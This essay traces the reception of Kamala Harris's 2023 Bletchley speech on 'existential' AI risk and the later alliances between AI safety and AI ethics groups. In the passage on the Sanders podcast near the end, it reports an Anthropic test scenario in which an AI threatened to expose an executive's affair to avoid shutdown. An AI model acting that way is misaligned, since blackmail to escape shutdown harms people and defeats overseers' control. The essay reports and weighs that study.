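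A reporter asked Harris the next day whether the leaders she had met now understood the full spectrum better. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley*, replied that the American voice had been significant and that "we have had, I think, a great impact there". She didn't name any leader who had changed their mind. She added that disinformation was one of the biggest worries of most heads of state she had talked to, which would make it the easiest of her four examples to persuade other governments to take seriously.

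Other news reports were less dramatic than Politico's. PBS's *Nations pledge to work together to contain catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, an Associated Press report, says Harris wants the world to address the full spectrum of risks, "not just existential threats such as massive cyberattacks or AI-formulated bioweapons". It quotes her line that other harms "also feel existential", but otherwise uses the word only for the largest threats. *Nations Sign the Bletchley Declaration in Support of Ethical AI* (2023), from the trade newsletter ETCentric, reports that she warned that AI's existential threats "are very real" and calls this the prevailing view among the governments at the summit. That summary doesn't mention her remarks about health insurance.

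### Critics outside the two camps

The Spectator, a conservative British magazine, mocked the speech before Harris gave it. In *Kamala Harris's brain-dead AI plan*, Gray predicted that she would say AI brings many opportunities, and compared her usual speeches to the output of an early version of ChatGPT. This opinion of Harris has no bearing on what she said about existential threats.

Colwell heard the speech and mocked it in *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI* as "14 minutes of waffle". He also argued seriously that AI did not create the problems she described. "Humans are already pretty rotten at all of those things," he wrote, saying that insurers mistakenly dropped older people and courts jailed innocent men long before AI. He expected AI to correct human errors, and thought Harris imagined it creating errors out of nothing.

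He was right that these harms are old, but that doesn't settle whether AI makes them more or less common. UnitedHealth's denials of nursing care more than doubled after it adopted its prediction program. A tool meant to compensate for human error can also give people a reason to stop checking. In Kimberlee Williams's case, software and detectives made the same mistake, and the detectives' agreement with the software helped put her in jail.

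Colwell also wrote that Harris had talked about civil rights throughout her career, often very well, but that sometimes the issue is that the technology "might kill all of us, everyone, damn our rights". He predicted two political camps, and put Elon Musk, Dominic Cummings and others on the technology-minded right in the one that fears extinction. He wrote that Harris had picked the other camp, which considers that fear a cover for the real problem of bias and in which he also placed Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta.

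Harris had not called the fear of extinction a cover for anything. Colwell noted that she had acknowledged early in the speech that AI could kill everyone, though he complained that she had not said so explicitly. He seems to have inferred which side she was on from how much she talked about discrimination. Clegg is also an odd ally for her, since many of the groups that thanked her spend their time campaigning against companies like Meta.

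American Republicans paid more attention to another part of the speech. The Washington Examiner reported that the Republican National Committee had shared a clip in which Harris asked whether disinformation was not existential for democracy, but the committee's caption quoted her remark that AI could help fight the climate crisis. The clip is evidence that the party wanted to embarrass her, but only weak evidence that anyone there objected to the word "existential".

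Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors rapid adoption of AI, made the opposite complaint to Colwell's. In *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration’s Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US*, he expressed surprise that the United States had endorsed the idea that AI might destroy humanity. He wrote that Sunak had at least acknowledged that some experts thought this would never happen, while Harris "offered no such caveats". He feared that politicians would not fund progress in AI if they thought it brought catastrophe closer.

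The contrast with Sunak is fair, because Harris did not mention the experts who doubt that AI could end humanity. But Castro's shortened version of her sentence is stronger than the original. In his version, the existential threats of AI "could endanger the very existence of humanity". In the transcript, Harris first says that people often call certain threats by that name, and the words Castro replaced with an ellipsis introduce the reason for the name.

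Castro accused the United States of "equating conversations about AI safety with speculative concerns about existential risks", but he also left out the rest of Harris's passage, in which she argued that AI safety covers much more than that. He wanted American officials to seek international recognition for their new AI Safety Institute, which she had announced in the same speech. He probably would also have disliked her calling a cancelled healthcare plan "existential", but he was closer to her on the scope of AI safety than he realized.

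### The safety camp in November 2023

No major safety organization seems to have published a response to Harris's speech at the time. People in the safety camp were busy with the Bletchley Declaration, President Biden's new executive order on AI and the safety policies that companies had published for the summit. *On the UK Summit*, a LessWrong post by the widely read AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reviews the summit but does not seem to discuss the speech.

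Mowshowitz called the summit a success, mainly because governments had promised two more, but regretted that the declaration "neglected existential risk". He wrote that its word "catastrophic" was "not as good as existential or extinction". He also found it deeply disappointing that Sunak avoided the subject in his closing speech, having earlier named it as a priority.

By his account, two campaign groups reacted similarly. Control AI criticized the declaration for not mentioning extinction. PauseAI welcomed the plan to test models before their release, but wanted governments to step in before companies train them. Both groups want strict limits on advanced AI, which puts them at the more demanding end of the safety camp. Jess Whittlestone was pleased with the progress. Her organization, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, signed the statement with the Algorithmic Justice League.

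People who noticed a missing word in the declaration did not object to the extra meaning Harris gave "existential" in her speech. Perhaps they thought the declaration mattered more, because 28 countries had agreed to it and future summits would build on it. Her speech committed nobody to her use of the word. The safety camp also had less to complain about because the measures she announced included an American AI Safety Institute and a requirement that developers report their safety tests. Commenters under Mowshowitz's post praised the plans for such institutes.

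Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on existential risk, published a summary titled *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK’s Plans*. Its writer reported the conclusion of Schaake's session without objecting to the word "existential". A neutral summary is weak evidence of approval, but the looser use of the word does not seem to have caused much alarm in a community that had used it more strictly for two decades.

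### The safety camp during the 2024 campaign

Interest in the speech grew after Biden left the presidential race in July 2024 and Harris became the likely Democratic candidate. Within days, Shakeel Hashim published *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation* in Transformer, the AI policy newsletter he runs. He presented her as good news for people who wanted AI regulation. He cited the London speech as evidence that she took existential risk seriously, because she had acknowledged that AI might "endanger the very existence of humanity".

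Hashim also reported that she wanted to broaden "AI safety" to cover present harms, and he quoted her definition in full. He wrote that she wanted this "along with" action on catastrophic risks, which matches the speech. He did not mention her four questions. His subheading is slightly inaccurate because it says she called for legislation to tackle existential risks. She had asked for legislation to strengthen AI safety, which by her definition could mean a law about hospital software.

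A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people in that movement discuss how to do the most good, read the speech less favorably. *The case for contributing to the 2024 US election*, a post there, argued that a second Trump presidency would be much worse for liberal democracy than a Harris one. Its author had cited the London speech as a sign that Harris was concerned about existential risk, which the commenter called "a very generous interpretation".

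The commenter pointed out that Harris was in Britain for a summit on the largest dangers of AI and could hardly have ignored them without snubbing an ally. She covered them in a few sentences, then offered "a series of non-sequiturs" about healthcare, deepfakes and prison, and spent the rest of the speech on issues such as privacy and discrimination. The commenter argued that nobody who truly feared human extinction would treat one person's insurance trouble as much the same thing, and concluded that she was "basically rejecting AI safety", citing Politico's "rebuke" in support. The commenter also suggested that Trump might be better on the subject, because he had at least described how a deepfake could start a war.

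This is partly persuasive. Harris spent very little time on the largest threats, and her choice of examples suggests that present harms interested her more. But she never called the two kinds of harm the same, and the commenter counted the rule on reporting safety tests among her other concerns, although the safety camp had wanted such a rule. "Rejecting" is also the wrong word for a speaker who called the largest threats profound and asked for global action on them. The narrower claim that the speech is poor evidence of any deep worry about extinction is easier to defend.

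The post's author accepted that narrower claim and rewrote the passage to say that Harris focuses mostly on present harms but "has expressed some concern about existential risk". The author also added that Harris's examples implicitly gave global threats a lower priority, and kept the quotation about the existence of humanity.

Another participant thought the wording mattered much less than the administration's record. Politicians have to please voters, donors and allies, so their speeches reveal little about what they believe but can still indicate what they will do. By November 2023 the administration had issued the executive order, created the AI Safety Institute and obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies. The Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so on his first day back in office. The same participant suggested that a politician who wants to regulate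 biased algorithms may become more willing to regulate AI in general, so Harris's interest in present harms could be an advantage even for people who worry mainly about extinction.

In a separate discussion on the forum, a commenter wrote that the questions about the older man and the woman showed "at best ignorance of the meaning" of "existential". This is probably wrong, because Harris had explained moments earlier that people call the largest threats existential because they could endanger humanity's existence. She knew that sense of the word and went beyond it on purpose, as her officials told Politico. The commenter also assumed that the technical meaning is the only one.

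Other people in that discussion disagreed. One liked the phrases "full spectrum" and "additional" because they did not dismiss existential risk. Another guessed that Harris might take the risk seriously but find it easier to win support for regulation by talking about problems people already had. A third said that anyone who treats such problems as equal to the end of civilization can't be taking that threat seriously.

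These exchanges are weak evidence of what the safety camp thought. They involve a handful of people on one forum, months after the speech, and most of them were arguing about whether to support a candidate. The two harshest critics may be the same person, since one refers to an earlier comment on the subject and both rely on the Politico article. Nobody seems to have surveyed AI safety researchers about the speech.

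In Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI*, published during the same campaign, the journalist Ben Guarino wrote that Harris had broadened the definition of "existential" beyond human extinction by presenting deepfakes and disinformation as existential problems "for their targets". He didn't say whether he thought this was a good idea. Unlike Kak, he kept Harris's qualification that these harms are existential for the victim.

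### Why readers drew opposite conclusions

Much of the disagreement follows from which part of the passage each reader used.

| Reader | What the reader drew on | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Castro | Threats to humanity | Harris endorsed existential risk |
| ETCentric | Threats to humanity | She warned that the risk is real |
| Transformer | Threats to humanity and the "full spectrum" | She takes the risk seriously and wants a wider agenda |
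| Associated Press | Both kinds of threat | She added present harms to the list |
| Forum critic | Both kinds of threat | She all but rejected AI safety |
| Colwell | Mostly the four questions | She sided with people worried about bias |
| Kak | Denied healthcare and false imprisonment | Present harms are existential |

The Associated Press and the forum critic both used the two halves of the passage and still disagreed, so selective quotation can't be the whole explanation. Harris's wording also allowed for disagreement. When she said that people call certain threats existential "because, of course," they could end humanity, she might have been reporting their reason or agreeing with it. The "of course" makes agreement more likely, but she gave no argument and no estimate of the danger, so a skeptical listener could take the sentence as a courtesy to her hosts.

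"Additional" could also be read in two ways. Taken literally, it doesn't make the first set of threats less important. But the summit's organizers had deliberately kept bias and misinformation off most of their agenda, and people who agreed with that choice could see any addition as a loss of focus. Harris's sentence would probably have sounded less like a rebuke at a conference on consumer protection.

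Readers also had different ideas of what Harris should have said. Castro did not want governments to lend authority to talk of extinction, so he objected to even one unqualified sentence about it. The forum critic wanted extinction to come first and found one sentence far too little. The Bletchley Declaration also drew opposing criticisms, with Castro accusing it of legitimizing existential risk while Control AI complained that it did not mention extinction at all.

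The Associated Press's account came closest to the text of the speech. Harris accepted the largest threats as real and asked for action on other harms too. How much she cared about each can only be inferred, and a passage of a few minutes is little evidence.

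## Whether the wider definition built a coalition

The groups that praised Harris in November 2023 already agreed with her, so their praise doesn't show that she united anyone. If her wider definition of AI safety had built a coalition, the two camps should have gone on to make joint demands and share institutions or money, and what they built should have survived a change of government. The definition did poorly by these standards. The American institute founded on it lost its work on discrimination within two years. The camps began to campaign together in 2025 and 2026, but over particular demands, and they mostly used "existential" in the narrower sense or avoided it.

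### The American institute and the ten foundations

On the day of the speech, Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the federal agency for technical standards. The White House gave the institute work that both camps wanted: testing AI systems for "dangerous capabilities" and writing guidance for regulators on algorithmic discrimination, privacy and the labeling of AI-generated content.

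In practice, the institute did more for the safety camp. It hired Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, as its head of AI safety. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models, and that autumn it worked with its British counterpart to test whether new models could aid biological research or cyberattacks. It also worked on fake images, and at a meeting of national institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, governments and funders promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, including sexual images made without the subjects' consent. This was the closest the institute came to helping the woman in Harris's speech. It does not seem to have published comparable guidance on discrimination.

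The institute also ran a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits. Its members included the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the extinction statement, and Alexandra Reeve Givens's Center for Democracy and Technology. The camps thus shared an institution for a while, though membership committed them to very little.

Harris also announced that ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar, had committed more than $200 million. The foundations organized the work around democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, workers, transparency, and international rules. None of these areas is about extinction or loss of control, although Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* mentions steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms".

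It is unclear how much of the money was new, and Harris may have done more to coordinate and publicize existing grants than to create new ones. Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* describes the $200 million as already invested, and Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* reports that some of the funders had begun making grants. The foundations promised to meet the next year to review progress, but nobody seems to have published an account of what the $200 million paid for.

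The foundations' work outlasted the Biden administration, which did not control their money. In October 2025, ten foundations began Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million program. Six of them were also among the ten behind Harris's announcement. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) lists the program's fields as the arts, labor, democracy, education and security. Humanity AI gave one of its grants to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, belonged to neither group of foundations, so the two kinds of work still had largely separate funders.

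### From Bletchley to Paris

The next international summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closer than Bletchley to covering the full spectrum of risks Harris had described. Governments there named safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals, and 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks from their most capable models.

France hosted the next summit in Paris in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, covering access for poorer countries, jobs, energy use and the dominance of a few companies. Safety advocates were dismayed. Daniel Eth, an AI governance researcher, complained that a leaked draft avoided loss of control and AI-assisted weapons and focused instead on diversity and inclusion. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, thought the hosts had removed all discussion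 of safety, risks and harms. Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both called the summit a missed opportunity.

The complaint about harms is overstated. The final statement mentioned the earlier safety commitments and promised more work on threats to reliable information, one of Harris's four subjects. But it contained little for anyone worried about extinction, and safety advocates could reasonably see it as what they would get if "AI safety" came to include every social effect of AI.

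Economic interests probably did more than inclusion to displace extreme risks in Paris. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to promote more than €100 billion of investment in French AI. JD Vance, who had succeeded Harris as vice president, told the delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement. A British spokesman said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security.

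At Bletchley, the organizers had left most work on bias and misinformation to other forums, and the Paris organizers did the same with loss of control. The two meetings had very different hosts and aims, but both suggest that governments find it easier to include all kinds of harm in a definition than to cover all of them on a summit agenda. The next host, India, called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit, so "safety" did not return to the title.

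### What the two institutes dropped

Three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

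| Institute | Work announced in 2023 | Work announced in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| British | Everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse |
| American | Dangerous capabilities, discrimination, labeling, privacy | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, risks from foreign AI systems |

Both governments kept testing for dangerous capabilities and dropped work on discrimination. Neither institute now offers much to a Black man whom police arrest after a false facial recognition match. But the governments didn't drop all work on present harms. The British institute, which mainly gave up work on fairness, set up a team to work with the Home Office on crimes that already hurt people, such as AI-assisted fraud and AI-generated images of child abuse. Its researchers also helped run the large British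 study of political persuasion by AI models, which came out after the institute changed its name.

### Did the wider definition make AI safety a partisan target?

One possible explanation for the American institute's fate is that Democrats had tied AI safety to bias and disinformation, which the parties were already fighting over. If so, a narrower program about weapons and loss of control might have kept Republican support. There is evidence for and against this explanation.

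The 2024 Republican platform accused Biden's executive order on AI of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas", according to Chatham House's *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024). Three days after taking office, Trump ordered a policy of developing AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In March 2025, *Wired* reported that NIST had told outside scientists working with the institute to stop using the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration asked NIST to remove misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risks, and asked the renamed center to test advanced models for threats to national security. The administration objected by name to the subjects Harris had wanted to include but still wanted work on the rest, which is roughly what the hypothesis predicts.

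But Britain's Labour government, which had no such quarrel with civil rights groups, also dropped bias. The Trump administration also disliked nearly all AI regulation. When Trump repealed Biden's order, he also ended the rule on reporting safety tests, which had nothing to do with race or disinformation. If bias had been the only objection, that rule should have been easy to keep.

Harris's speech also wasn't much to blame. None of these official complaints was about calling a wrongful imprisonment "existential". Biden signed his order, which dealt with both discrimination and dangerous models, two days before she spoke, and Republicans had been attacking federal work on disinformation since at least 2022. Most likely, combining the two issues gave opponents an easy way to describe AI safety as left-wing, but they also wanted to avoid slowing the industry and would have put pressure on even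 a narrower program.

### A fight over state laws

The two camps had more success when they opposed the same bill. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. The ban was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Both camps stood to lose from it, because it threatened Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination and Tennessee's protection for musicians' voices, as well as a New York bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

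Civil rights groups, unions, child safety campaigners and safety organizations could each defend the laws they cared about without having to agree on which mattered most. Forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors also objected, many because they thought the decision belonged to the states.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a softer version of the ban, then turned against it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #123*, the ban came dangerously close to passing before she backed out. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even senators who had promoted the ban voted to remove it once it was sure to fail.

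Its supporters tried again that autumn but failed to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's discrimination law for criticism, which supports the partisan hypothesis, but it did not exempt laws about catastrophic risk. Trump did ask in the order that any federal law leave the states free to protect children. By then, child safety was the present harm most likely to win votes from both parties.

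### Two statements against superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Okezue Bell's group had consulted in 2023, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do so safely. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, among the signatories. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed.

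The preamble gave several reasons for concern, including economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties, national security and possible extinction. Someone could sign while caring about only one of these, so people who would never have agreed on a definition of AI safety could make the same demand. But that demand concerned machines that didn't yet exist, not the harms that workers and victims of discrimination already faced.

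*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) went further toward what the ethics camp wanted. Hardin (2026) writes in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that its supporters wrote it in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Its 33 principles include a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, but also legal liability for developers, control over personal data, safety tests for chatbots, and a rule that AI used in medicine or law must meet the professional duties of those fields. That last rule might have helped the older man in Harris's speech, if it extended to insurers.

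The list of supporters is the best evidence of a coalition. It includes ControlAI and PauseAI, two of the most demanding safety groups, along with the actors' union and the AFL-CIO's technology institute. Meredith Whittaker is also on it, although she is suspicious of the safety camp's fears. At least four members of the coalition that thanked Harris in November 2023 signed too, including the Tech Oversight Project, Public Citizen, Encode and the American Federation of Teachers.

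The principles do not use the word "existential", but one opposes AI development that would "irreversibly limit our agency over our future", which is close to Bostrom's idea of a permanent loss of potential. They also don't mention discrimination or wrongful arrest, which Harris had illustrated with the example of a young father. This may be because the coalition, the broadest formed since her speech, included Bannon and several conservative religious groups and would have struggled to agree on those subjects.

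The Future of Life Institute organized both statements and planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements supporting regulation. A coalition that depends so heavily on one safety organization could reflect its priorities more than its partners'. But there is some evidence that the institute has also supported other groups' priorities. In 2026, labor groups sent Congress a letter asking it to protect workers from discrimination and other harms when employers use AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) records that the Future of Life Institute added its name after they had sent it. Signing a letter takes little effort, but the institute signed this one even though it contained no requests about superintelligence.

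### Sanders and "The Existential Threat of AI"

On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion at the Capitol called "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation". Although he had spent decades campaigning on wages, healthcare and the power of the rich, he used "existential" in the title to refer to the risk of people losing control of AI, not to a lost job or a cancelled healthcare plan.

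Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, sat with Sanders. Two Chinese experts joined by video: Zeng Yi, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan, who chairs China's national committee of experts on AI governance. Responsible Statecraft reported that before the event began, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for inviting foreigners to tell Americans how to regulate AI. Sanders replied that if Trump could meet China's president, scientists from the two countries could talk too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

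The fullest news account is Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Sanders told the audience that four companies would spend nearly $700 billion on data centers that year, equivalent to a Manhattan Project every three weeks. He said the richest people were building "a runaway train with no brakes". He cited the 2023 extinction statement and complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat.

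Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, and all four guests agreed that such warnings were not exaggerated. Tegmark thought the risk was probably higher. He compared humanity's future to that of zoo animals, which are kept by a smarter species. Krueger argued that companies want AI agents to do everything people can do, and that people would then lose their importance to society, their power and finally the resources they need to live. Kulveit and colleagues had given a similar account of gradual disempowerment the year before.

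The Chinese guests had different concerns. Zeng said today's systems already pose catastrophic risks, partly because people overestimate how much the machines understand. He was more hopeful than Krueger, and thought a superintelligence might learn compassion if people treated one another and animals better. Xue called international efforts fragmented, rejected the idea of a race between China and the United States, and worried that much of the world would have no access to AI.

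Tegmark also raised present harms. He talked about Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, and said that competition with China was no excuse for letting companies profit from such things. Her son's death was an individual catastrophe of the kind Harris had described, and Tegmark made it part of his case for regulation without needing to call it existential.

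Sanders ended by saying that "we have a global crisis dealing with the survival of the human race". Tegmark was pleased by what he jokingly called a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", which he said had emerged in the previous five months.

### Why Bender, Hanna and Maréchal objected

Five days later, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna played clips of the event on their podcast with their guest Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher at Northeastern University who was speaking for herself. In the episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), all three regret that a politician they respect on labor now believes in a danger they consider imaginary. Maréchal had attended an event he held with union leaders a few weeks earlier and mostly admired it.

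Bender and Hanna mainly argue that superintelligence is made up. Bender expects nobody will ever build it. She describes AI agents as text-producing machines that people have connected to other software, so that they take random actions in the world. When Krueger said that leading companies used AI to write almost all their code, Hanna called this false and asked for evidence. She added that companies choose tests that reveal little about real work.

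Hanna is right that a high test score doesn't prove a system can do a job. But AI now writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research, so Krueger was much closer to the truth. This doesn't prove that superintelligence will arrive or that it would be dangerous, but in light of it, the claim that superintelligence will never arrive needs a better argument than the three speakers gave.

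Tegmark had also described an AI that threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. Maréchal asked whether that really happened, and Bender answered that Anthropic had been writing interactive fiction with its model Claude. The company and executive in the scenario were invented, but Anthropic had not told the model to blackmail anyone. Text from an invented scenario is more worrying when the same kind of system can send real emails.

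Maréchal raised a different objection, about responsibility. She pointed out that people who discuss nuclear weapons never imagine that the bombs decide for themselves, whereas Sanders's guests treated AI as the decision-maker. She worries that this excuses the people who build the technology and profit from it. That can happen, but Sanders blamed the richest people in the world in his opening remarks. Bender herself noticed that Krueger seemed to hold the companies partly accountable, and guessed that this might have won Sanders over.

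Bender also doubted the comparison with nuclear treaties, because governments would be making promises about what private companies do. Treaties have overcome this practical difficulty before. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to control private chemical companies and let inspectors into their plants.

Hanna thought Sanders mentioned labor and data centers only in passing and spent most of the evening on doom. She said California's vetoed bill on catastrophic risks had crowded out policy on discrimination, labor and copyright. She offered no figures to support this claim, and the state's new deepfake laws are evidence against it, but she may be right about particular bills that never got a hearing.

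Maréchal's objection bears most directly on a coalition. She said progressives in Washington were allying with effective altruists because both groups opposed the technology industry's right wing, and because effective altruists were spending heavily on elections, fellowships and think tanks. People in progressive nonprofits had told her the same policies would reduce both discrimination and existential risk. She answered, "that's not possible, because the X-risk thing is made up".

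This follows only if the risk is zero. If there is some risk, independent testing or legal liability could reduce it while also protecting people from discrimination. Even if there is none, the two groups could want the same law for different reasons, as they did when they defended state laws in 2025. Maréchal has a stronger case when she warns about money and priorities. A progressive group that takes a safety donor's money may end up working on superintelligence instead of wrongful arrests.

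### Sanders, Bannon and the rest of 2026

Sanders did not change course, and in September he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on advanced AI until a new regulator had written safety rules. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some models already on sale might meet that definition. The ban would not cover the much simpler software that insurers and police departments use, although other bills Sanders supports deal with deepfakes and personal data.

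On 15 September, Sanders and Bannon spoke from the same stage in Washington, at another event organized by the Future of Life Institute. Sanders called regulating AI "as American as apple pie", and both men attacked the industry's power. But their plans for China would be hard to combine. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reports that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a pause with China, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology first.

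Some Republicans in Congress had similar worries. In September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to government tests, including tests of whether a system could escape human control. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists one cosponsor from each party. Democrats were divided. *AI Tech Brief* reports that moderates who feared falling behind China opposed a freeze on data centers, and that many senior Democrats wanted to wait for the next Congress before proposing rules for the most advanced models.

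On 1 December 2026, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that he talked about jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being, and then the possibility that AI could escape human control and "threaten the very existence of humanity". Harris had used almost the same words about humanity in London. The conservative writer Mary Chastain objected that his regulations might strengthen the technology monopolies he opposes (*Bernie Sanders Uses AI Extinction Fears to Push for Government Regulation*, 2026). Her objection is fair for licenses and reviews, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones, but weaker for an outright ban on what the largest companies are trying to build.

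The coalition has so far had more success stopping a law that both camps disliked than passing one that both want. Congress has not passed Sanders's ban.

### How much credit belongs to the wording

Sanders's use of "existential" makes it harder to argue that Harris's wider definition brought the camps together. In an NPR interview, *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, he discussed the damage to privacy, children's mental health and democracy, then mentioned deepfakes, and only then came to "the existential threat" that AI might become smarter than people and independent of them. He covered most of Harris's spectrum of harms but reserved the word for the most extreme. Harris did much the same in Seoul in October 2026.

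Her broader definition of AI safety has a somewhat better claim to credit. It gave civil society groups a reason to take part in the American institute's work, and some of the groups that thanked her later signed a declaration with PauseAI. But those groups had other reasons to join. By 2026, AI was far more capable, parents were blaming chatbots for their children's deaths, and companies were putting money into elections. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* adds that safety advocates, who had long preferred technical research and quietly persuading powerful people, were turning to public protest. Unions and parents were more useful allies for a movement that needed large crowds.

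The demand for a wider definition was also older than the speech. Nobody from either camp seems to have said that the speech persuaded them to work with the other, which makes it harder to credit Harris. The alliances of 2025 and 2026 might well have formed without her speech.
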